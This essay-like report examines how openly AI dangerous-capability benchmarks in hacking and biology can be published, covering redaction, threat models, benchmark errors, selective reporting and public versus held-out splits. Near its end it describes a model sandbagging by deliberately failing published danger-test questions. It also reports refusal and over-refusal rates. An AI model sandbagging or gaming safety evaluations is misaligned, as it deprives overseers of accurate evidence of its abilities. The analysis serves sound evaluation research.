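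Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had to decide what to publish in *MobileCybench* about flaws that had not yet been fixed. Their benchmark has agents attack 13 real Android apps. It uses 495 "probes", programs that check whether an attack has broken a security rule, for example by changing a record that the attacker shouldn't be able to change. The work uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws. By the time of the paper, the apps' maintainers had confirmed 12 of them and patched 7.

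The team published the apps, the software for running the tests and all the probes. It withheld the agents' working attacks, the records of their runs and material on flaws that were not yet public. This keeps attackers from copying a finished attack, but they may still find one themselves. All five agents in the study found four of the same flaws, and the apps are open-source, so an attacker with a similar agent could probably find those flaws without the benchmark.

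A team can write its own vulnerable software for a test, so that publishing a solution would not expose anyone's real system. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tests reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) on programs written for the benchmark.

Defenders also gain more from open hacking tests than from open biology tests. Li and colleagues note that most hacking knowledge is useful for both attack and defense, while some areas of biology are mainly useful for attack. Thousands of software maintainers may also benefit from a better way to find flaws, and no test owner could vet them all. The main users of a biology test are people who build safeguards for AI models, and its owner can send many of them a private copy. Marshall and colleagues plan to share BioTIER this way, so that AI developers can test models before release. Its 542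 prompts check whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer safe ones. Academic researchers and small developers may still struggle to get access to private tests, which is partly why WMDP was created.

### Threat models as maps for attackers

Even a test with harmless questions can reveal which dangers experts take seriously. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes, focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The selection alone might interest an attacker, though it probably adds little to the lists of regulated pathogens that governments already publish. A detailed account of the steps from a pathogen to an attack would add much more.

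In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) defend publishing threat models for ordinary software against the objection that this gives attackers a roadmap. In their view, a threat model explains how a product is protected, and if a company is afraid to publish it, the product probably has a weakness that the company should fix. They add that determined attackers make their own roadmaps. Iran presumably kept the details of its Natanz nuclear facility secret, but the Stuxnet computer attack still hit it.

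Their position paper leaves the testing of its claims to future work. Stuxnet shows that secrecy can fail against an unusually capable attacker, but it is weak evidence about attackers who would struggle to make their own roadmap. They also assume that whoever publishes the threat model can fix the weaknesses it describes. A software company often can, but an AI evaluator who describes a route to a biological weapon usually has to rely on others to close it, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

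Their argument therefore supports publishing threat models much more strongly for hacking tests than for biology tests. Even in biology, an evaluator can name broad categories of risk without describing the steps. Marshall and colleagues, for example, published the three risk levels they use to sort their prompts. The highest level covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the lowest covers ordinary biology that a model should never refuse to discuss.

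### METR and Auto-GPT

Evaluators try to find out how capable a model can be, so they may discover ways to make it more capable. METR, then called ARC Evals, considered this risk in 2023. It had written software that let language models act as agents, and published a report on whether those agents could carry out tasks such as a targeted phishing attack.

In a note on the risks of publication, ARC Evals acknowledged that research like its own could make it easier to develop and use dangerous abilities. OpenAI had described ARC Evals' earlier tests in the GPT-4 system card, the company's report on the model's safety. The creator of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps, said this description had inspired him. ARC Evals concluded that the chance of advancing agents' capabilities was "not merely hypothetical".

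ARC Evals thought that a program like Auto-GPT would probably have appeared soon anyway, since LangChain, another tool for building agents, had been developed independently before ARC Evals published its work. It released the report to improve understanding of dangerous capabilities and how to test for them, hoping this would help people identify dangerous models before they caused a catastrophe.

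ARC Evals did not publish the complete transcripts of its agents' runs or its more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Researchers could ask for access, and ARC Evals planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall and done little to advance dangerous capabilities, although its staff held a range of opinions. It chose caution because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns and there had been little public discussion of the question.

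The Auto-GPT case is weak evidence that publishing a test causes harm. It rests on one person's account of what inspired him, and Auto-GPT was a general tool that people could use for harmless purposes. The case also shows a limit of redaction, since withholding transcripts would not have stopped Auto-GPT's author. He had seen only a description of the tests, and apparently took from it the idea that a language model could work as an agent.

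### Sharing elicitation methods

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes between what evaluators should share and what may be too sensitive. It sets out research priorities and draws on a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It suggests that a company or country may benefit from warning others when a new AI system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. But it warns that sharing a technique may be risky if the technique not only measures a system's dangerous abilities but also brings out greater ones.

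This distinction is hard to apply because a good capability test needs strong elicitation. An evaluator needs improvements like those of Project Naptime to avoid underestimating a model, and an attacker with access to the same model could use them too. A published method may also keep working on later models, whereas the answer to one hacking task helps only with that task.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) discusses sharing evaluation methods among government institutes. Sharing complete methods would let more institutes test models, but a leak could help malicious people elicit the abilities that the tests are meant to detect.

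Some researchers publish a test but restrict the software that helps models pass it. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) open-sources CTFKnow, a test of hacking knowledge, but makes CTFAgent, a system that improves models' performance on hacking challenges, available only after a review. In biology, experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed about how much evaluators should publish about elicitation.

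### Results as a guide to choosing a model

Zhang and colleagues withheld their agents' attacks but published how well the agents did and how often they refused, which an attacker could use to choose a model. In one setting, the agent had to write a malicious app that would attack another app on the same phone. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, breaking at least one security rule in 53.8% of the apps when it had no access to their source code. Across all settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25%. The team saw no refusals in the available transcripts of the other agents.

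Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker that shows how often leading models refuse dangerous biology questions. They warn that malicious people can collect harmful information by combining answers from several models with different safeguards. The tracker could show such a person which models to try first. But anyone can ask a model a question and see whether it refuses, so the tracker probably saves an attacker only a little time. It also puts public pressure on developers whose models answer too freely.

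Capability results are harder for attackers to reproduce, since few could build a test like AISI's 32-step network. Often attackers wouldn't need to, because they could try the newest model from a leading developer themselves. Results are more useful to an attacker when they are surprising, such as when they show that a cheap model with weak safeguards is unusually good at virology.

### Tests as training material

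Someone who wants a more dangerous model could also use a test to train one. Questions with fixed answers seem poorly suited to this, since a model may just memorize the answers, as the small models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment did.

Tasks that a model can practice are more useful. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) turned 658 hacking challenges into working environments for AI agents, then trained open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on only 486 records of agents' runs in those environments. The trained models beat strong competitors by up to 9.9% on three hacking benchmarks, and one with 32 billion parameters approached the performance of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Written solutions to the challenges were an important part of the training method.

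These benchmarks consist of exercises, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the models became at real attacks. But it suggests that records of agents' runs are valuable training material, which supports the decisions by ARC Evals and Zhang and colleagues to withhold theirs. The 495 probes that Zhang and colleagues published might also be useful for training. Each probe automatically detects a successful attack, even one that uses a previously unknown flaw, so a developer could train a model to find new flaws by rewarding it whenever it sets off a probe. The apps' maintainers could use the same method to find flaws before attackers do.

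Biology tests are less useful for this kind of training, because a program usually can't check whether a laboratory procedure would work. Other data probably matter more. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's dangerous biological abilities are closely tied to the type of data it was trained on. The paper proposes five levels for classifying pathogen data and reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI such as developing biological weapons.

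Li and colleagues found that a model can also regain hazardous knowledge without training on the test questions. They used unlearning to remove hacking knowledge from a small open-weight model, then trained it on text from GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Its score on the hacking part of WMDP recovered.

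## What goes wrong when tests are secret

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train for and less useful to attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in its questions or seeing which dangers it leaves out. The test's owner can publish only the results it likes, and everyone else has to trust organizations that often have a stake in the outcome.

Most of the evidence for these problems comes from coding and mathematics benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of a dangerous-capability test, possibly because these tests are secret. Coding benchmarks are at least closely related to such tests, since OpenAI tracks models' programming ability as part of its Preparedness Framework.

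### Mistakes in questions and graders

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and the surrounding code, then writes a fix. A program grades the fix by running tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the 500-problem benchmark would be flawed.

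Most of the flaws caused the grader to reject correct work. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description. In another, the tests checked fixes for three bugs, although the description mentioned only one. A dangerous-capability test with flaws like these could wrongly certify a model as safe, because the model might do the harmful task correctly and still fail.

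OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate review by engineers, five per task, counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

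Some flaws in SWE-bench Pro had the opposite effect, because the tests checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The leading models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Excluding the 200 broken tasks leaves 531, so models must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

FrontierMath is a mostly private set of very hard mathematics problems owned by Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page lists only 12 public problems. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June and removed another 12, a total of 42% of the set.

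| Benchmark | Public part | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | All 500 problems | 138 problems that o3 often failed | About 82 with serious flaws |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 200 or 249 broken, depending on the review |
| FrontierMath | 12 of 350 problems | The whole set, with AI help | 135 corrected and 12 removed |

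### Whether openness exposed the mistakes

The mostly private benchmark had the highest share of errors, but we can't conclude from these audits that secrecy was the reason. The auditors selected problems differently and counted different kinds of flaws, and research-level mathematics is hard to check even when it's public. Epoch also found the errors without publishing the problems. OpenAI thinks better AI models have made benchmark flaws much easier to find, so the owner of a secret biology test could now run a similar review privately.

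Openness did allow a faster check by someone with no connection to the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro on 23 February 2026. By the next day, a user of the forum LessWrong had audited 100 random problems with help from Anthropic's Claude and posted the results as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. Many of the tests barely checked the required function. One set of tests could be passed only with a wrong answer, because the original programmers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and the benchmark included their mistake.

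A commenter on that post later checked the whole benchmark and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Outsiders who find errors in a public test can't make its owner fix them.

FrontierMath's errors took longer to find. Epoch had announced the benchmark in November 2024, about a year and a half before the correction. A second review of 35 problems had given an early warning, finding two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. But Epoch also took until January 2026 to correct an error in one of the few public problems, nearly 11 months after the date of the public set. Several models had been correctly answering the misstated version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page.

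Errors in a secret test can still be found, but the owner decides whether to look for them and whether to admit them. Epoch did both, but a developer that wants to release a model has less reason to look for errors in a test that the model has just passed.

### Gaps that outsiders can't see

A reader who can't see a test's questions can't tell which ones are missing. Prandi and colleagues found no questions on self-replication or evading oversight in six popular benchmarks, but they could not say whether developers' confidential tests covered these capabilities.

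In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that a private benchmark gives its owner sole control over the questions, the scoring and who may take the test. Outsiders then can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or a favorable choice of questions. For example, two models that each solve half of all tasks of some kind would score 100% and 0% on a test containing only tasks that the first solves and the second fails.

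Wohnig and colleagues see a milder version of this in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. Its organizers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model. Wohnig and colleagues could raise this objection because they knew how the organizers chose the questions. Evaluators could publish how they choose questions and which topics they cover without revealing the questions themselves.

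Outsiders also can't assume that developers are filling the gaps in private. The review of twelve companies' safety policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave most of them scores near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The policies mostly dealt with familiar categories such as weapons and hacking. But the review assessed written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises.

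### Publishing only the best result

Even a test with good questions can mislead if its users choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a well-known public ranking of AI models, had this problem in 2025. Visitors to the site type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with a statistical model that accounts for the strength of each opponent.

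Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and then publish the rating of only one. In data from January to March 2025, they identified 10 private versions from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had 16 more on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

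A measured rating is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happen to vote. If a developer tests N versions and publishes the highest rating, it will tend to publish one that was lucky. In symbols, where r₁ to r_N are the measured ratings of equally good versions,

E[max(r₁, …, r_N)] > E[r₁].

The left side is the average published rating, and the right side is the average rating of a developer who submits only one version.

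Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling the organizers. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of this size is unsurprising. With margins like that, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated roughly 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

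The paper also simulates versions that differ in quality, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. The real-world experiment is more reliable evidence that selection matters, though it involved only two pairs.

Several members of the team work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their models less often than its competitors. They disclosed this, and much of their data is public.

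The site's operators replied that they publish a rating only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that a developer can still try dozens of versions and keep the winner. In a longer response, the organization, now called Arena, argued that the bias soon disappears as visitors cast new votes on the released model. It also promised to state openly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 at once, the site would mark the winner's rating as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

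Arena's argument is reasonable for a public ranking that keeps adding results. It doesn't apply to a private test for dangerous capabilities that a developer runs once before release, since nobody adds new results afterwards to correct a lucky one.

A developer hoping to avoid restrictions would choose the lowest score on a danger test. It would be fine to release the least dangerous version, but the developer might instead report a score from a run that went badly by chance or from a method that keeps scores low. The method can change the score a great deal. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts.

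### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch kept the FrontierMath benchmark private largely so that AI developers could not train on it. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. Many didn't know that an AI company had paid for the benchmark and would get the problems.

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became public on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced o3. Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but didn't say who owned the problems or could see them. After a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement, Epoch published the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem holdout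 set that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

A member of Epoch's staff responded to the post by saying that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's claim that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, but said that Epoch had not yet been able to verify it independently.

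Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by running many experimental models on them and continuing with whichever design did best. Singh and colleagues' work gives some idea of how much access to test material can help, although they did use it for training. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

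Epoch changed its practice in several ways. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work, and its FrontierMath pages now mention OpenAI's funding. When xAI, another developer, paid for an evaluation, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement. It also withheld more from OpenAI in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20 and their solutions.

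This made it possible to check whether access had helped. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems at least once in two runs. It solved five of the 20 that OpenAI had never received (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). The numbers are small and concern a later model than o3, but there is no sign in these results that OpenAI's access had inflated the score.

A developer that writes, runs and grades its own tests for dangerous capabilities has more control over them than OpenAI had over FrontierMath, and often there is no outside holdout set to check the results against. Internal checks are also weak in companies' written policies. Seven of the twelve companies in the review of safety policies scored 0% on the role they gave to internal auditors.

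### Scores without an argument

Developers publish many scores from their danger tests, but Stein-Perlman complains that they mostly don't explain why those scores mean a model is safe.

OpenAI's report on o3 gave results from four biology tests. The model did well on one that OpenAI said was close to saturation, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that level. It didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or which results would have led to a different one. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison.

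Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger protections it gave Claude Opus 4. It published thresholds for many of its tests, but Stein-Perlman found that it mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had led to the decision. In an earlier report, Anthropic had called one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It used the test again in the Claude 4 report without mentioning this.

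Readers also can't tell how well the developers elicited their models' abilities. On some of METR's RE-Bench tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman acknowledges choosing such examples selectively, because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison.

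Developers could answer most of this criticism without publishing any test questions. For example, they could say that they would have judged the model dangerous if it had scored above 60%. Readers could then hold them to that threshold, while attackers would learn almost nothing from it. The threshold might still be arbitrary, but publishing it would let other experts point that out.

These criticisms date from 2025. OpenAI's 2026 account of Astra was better in some respects, because it compared several kinds of evidence with a published threshold. But OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, which is easier to support than a claim that a model is safe. The account still gave no rule for deciding from the scores whether a model has reached the threshold. If a developer used the same approach to declare a model safe, readers could not tell how the scores led to that conclusion.

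### Testing before and after safeguards

A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities can mean that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to use it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test each model both in a version without safeguards that refuses nothing and with the safeguards that users will face. Different combinations of the two results have different consequences.

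| | The protected model refuses harmful requests | The protected model helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | Possibly safe now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Possibly safe behind controlled access, but not with public weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

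If a developer reports only that the protected model refuses dangerous requests, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous ability or has it and refuses to use it. The difference matters if someone bypasses the safeguards, steals the weights or uses a fine-tuning service to train the refusals away. Reporting only what the unprotected model can do leaves out how well the safeguards work. Even a finding that the unprotected model lacks the ability depends on good elicitation.

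Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published by early 2025. OpenAI's report on its o1 model compared the protected and unprotected versions in detail. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version for weapons-related abilities but didn't say how often it still refused, and Google tested only the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Meta published only one sentence about its weapons tests for Llama 3.1, saying that it had found no meaningful help to malicious people. Outside evaluators mostly tested protected models, possibly because they had no access to anything else.

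Outside access has improved in at least some cases. For example, AISI ran its July 2026 hacking tests with the companies' filters switched off. OpenAI's published hacking results for Astra don't come from the default version that ordinary users get, so readers would also need results for that version.

### Trusted evaluators and contaminated tests

Defenders of secrecy reply that not everyone needs to be able to check a result. A few trusted evaluators could receive the questions, repeat the test and confirm the score. Bowen and colleagues themselves make a similar proposal, that companies share detailed methods and results with government institutes when the material is too sensitive to publish.

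This would work well against selective reporting if the evaluators see every run, not just the ones a developer chooses. It would do less to catch errors, because two evaluators who use the same faulty answer key will get the same wrong score, so somebody also has to check the questions themselves. Independence is also hard to secure. Epoch was the kind of organization people trusted to run a private benchmark, but for a time its contract kept it from naming its funder.

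Another reply is that a public test may be even less trustworthy, because models can train on it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified supports this. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, it needed a specific detail to pass the tests, and its written reasoning referred to that detail from the software's later release notes. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the problem's ID number.

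Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score had risen by 6 percentage points in the previous six months, so contamination on that scale could raise a score by as much as half a year of apparent progress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

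A private test with mistakes is often better than a public one for ranking models. A wrong answer key affects every model that takes the test, though not always equally, while contamination favors whichever model has seen the most test questions. In a danger test, however, the evaluator compares each model's score with a fixed threshold. An undiscovered error that rejects correct answers can push every model below that threshold, even if the models are still ranked correctly.

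An evaluator who worries mainly about false certification therefore can't assume that secrecy is safer. Keeping the questions secret can stop a developer from training a model to fail them, but it also makes people less likely to notice when a grader rejects successful attacks. OpenAI concluded from its first audit that it should invest in privately written benchmarks, with trained reviewers grading the answers. That addresses contamination, but the reviewers' mistakes would be as hard for outsiders to find as mistakes in a private answer key.

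## Publishing part of a test and holding back the rest

A test's owner can publish the methods and results but not the questions, which lets outsiders judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. The owner can also publish some of the questions to show what the test is like, and the hidden ones then help reveal whether a model has trained on the published ones. A third option is to keep everything secret until the test is over, so that models can't learn it in advance, and then publish it so that anyone can look for mistakes.

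### Reporting on a secret test

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information about biology tests into three tiers by who should receive it. The public gets the research question, the area of biology, the type of test, the models tested, one example question, the main findings and the study's limitations. If the example names a dangerous virus, the evaluator removes the name. A trusted network of government agencies, researchers and other developers also gets full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and some information about elicitation. The most sensitive material goes only to those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer or a government agency. This material includes the unpublished questions, details of the training data that made the model better at the test, and ways to exploit a specific model.

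Eight of the 18 kinds of information can change tier depending on the results. For example, an evaluator would normally name the models it tested, but not if it found a serious weakness that attackers could exploit. It could share more once the developer fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders need the details to check such a claim, and attackers have little use for them if the model really can't do the harmful task. But if the claim is wrong because weak elicitation hid the ability, the published details might help an attacker find it, although they might also help an outside expert notice the mistake first.

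The tiers are mainly about what is safe to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what a reader needs to judge a result. Its reporting standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline such as human performance, and the interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It assesses the report, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

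STREAM asks developers for one example question and answer, not the whole test. They can redact most of the example as long as readers can still tell how complex the task is. They can also leave out other sensitive details without losing points if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party.

Suppose a developer has a secret test of 60 questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. Its new model gets 25 right, or 42%, while virologists average 58%. The developer concludes that the model can't give expert-level help.

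| Part of the test | What the public learns under the three tiers | What the public learns under STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The research question and the general field, virology | A novice with a small budget wants to grow a known virus, and why the test is relevant to that |
| Example | One question without the virus's name | One redacted question with an answer, and whether it is typical |
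| Construction and grading | The type of test and how the evaluator calculated the results | 60 short-answer questions, who wrote the answer key and who checked it |
| Elicitation | Perhaps the number of hours spent on it | Prompts, tools and token limits, or an outside party's statement about them |
| Results | 42% for the model and 58% for virologists | The same scores with margins of error, the number of runs, and how much time the virologists had |
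| Conclusion | The overall level of risk | Also that a score below 50% would rule out the ability, and whether the developer chose 50% before the test |

Under the tiers, a reader learns that the model did worse than virologists and has to trust the developer about the rest. Under STREAM, the reader can see that the model scored 42% on 60 questions and that the developer's limit was 50%. With so few questions, the score has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the model's true success rate could be above the limit. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of questions or the limit.

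STREAM's allowance for outside statements is harder to assess. A statement that a government institute has seen the elicitation methods is weaker evidence than a statement that the institute tried to improve on them and failed, so readers would need to know which the institute did.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had also worked on STREAM, used the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to assess reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. The companies had written them before the standard existed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that applied. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

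Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell from its description whether the questions required isolated facts or reasoning and planning. They argue that publishing one example would make this much clearer while keeping many of the benefits of secrecy.

They also found a case where the choice of test version changed what the scores seemed to show. OpenAI had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer from a list. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI reported which version it had used, but not how the choice might affect the result. SecureBio had not published its recommendation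 at the time.

### Public and held-out questions

A report can describe a test accurately even if the model has already seen the questions. To check whether it has, an evaluator can publish some of the questions, hold back the rest and compare the model's scores on the two sets.

Scale AI's *Fortress* is a test of safeguards with more than 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public. The prompts are designed to get a model to help with weapons, political violence or crime. Three language models judge each answer against four to seven yes-or-no questions written for that prompt, and the share of "yes" verdicts is the answer's risk score. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, so a model that refuses everything doesn't get a perfect result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the lowest risk scores, at about 13%, but refused 21% of the harmless prompts.

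Because this is a test of safeguards, a developer would want a low risk score. A model trained to refuse the public prompts would look safer on those than on the hidden ones. Scale AI's ranking gives each model a single risk score, so readers would have to run the public prompts themselves to look for such a gap.

The best-documented splits come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that don't measure dangerous abilities. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes two hidden sets. The organizers use the "semi-private" set to test commercial models through the companies' own servers, which creates some risk of a leak. They keep the fully private set for programs they can run themselves. The second version has 120 public evaluation tasks and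 240 hidden ones, and competition entries run on the hidden tasks without internet access, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026).

### What a gap between the scores shows

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 public questions correctly and 65 of 100 held-out ones. The gap is 15 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the evaluator used different questions of the same kind, is

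√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 points. The 95% range for the true gap is therefore roughly 3 to 27 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the evaluator can't tell whether the model gained a little from the public questions or a lot.

Both halves must be equally hard for the gap to be evidence that the model benefited from seeing the public questions. The simplest way to arrange this is to write all 200 questions and then divide them at random. Neither half will be systematically harder, and the standard error allows for differences that arise by chance. If the evaluator instead published the questions that seemed easiest or safest, a gap of 15 points might be due entirely to a difference in difficulty.

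An evaluator who didn't divide the questions at random can estimate the difference in difficulty by testing an older model, trained before the public half was published. If the older model got 60 public questions and 50 held-out ones right, difficulty could account for 10 points of the new model's 15-point gap. The remaining 5 points have a standard error of about 9 if the four scores are independent, so they are no evidence that the new model has seen the questions.

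Small gaps between scores on the two halves are hard to detect even when the halves are well matched. At scores around 70%, an evaluator needs nearly 700 questions in each half for a 5-point gap to be twice its standard error. A multiple-choice test can be that large, but a set of simulated company networks can't.

ARC-AGI shows how much the design of the split matters. For the second version, the organizers included only tasks that at least two people had solved in the three evaluation sets, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). They also evened out the distribution of difficulty across the sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A gap between scores on these sets is therefore reasonably informative. A system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.11% on the public tasks that its designer had used for tuning and 72.9% on the semi-private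 ones. The paper describes this as a sign of limited overfitting. But with 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of the gap is between 5 and 6 points, so the result is compatible with no overfitting or with a true gap of more than 10 points.

The third version splits the test differently. Its public environments are meant to show people what the test is like, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that they deliberately don't cover everything in the private set. Developers therefore can't prepare for the whole test by studying the public environments, but a lower score on the private set no longer shows that a model has seen the public ones.

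Researchers could use these comparisons more often. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, found that scores were typically 10–20% lower on private tasks than on public ones, but only 13 of 66 papers reported both.

On a dangerous-capability test, a model may instead score lower on the published questions than on the held-out ones. A model trained to fail the published questions might get 40 of them right and 65 of the held-out ones, which would be a strong sign of sandbagging. The scores will not differ if the model fails every question on the subject, as Oak did, or if both halves have leaked. The held-out half can leak when its prompts pass through the developer's servers during the test.

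### A simulation of hidden benchmarks

Hidden questions can also mislead if they test a different mix of skills from the public ones. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating the AI market. Six invented developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, while funders, a regulator and the media react to events. Each developer's model has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and the 13 benchmarks weight these areas differently.

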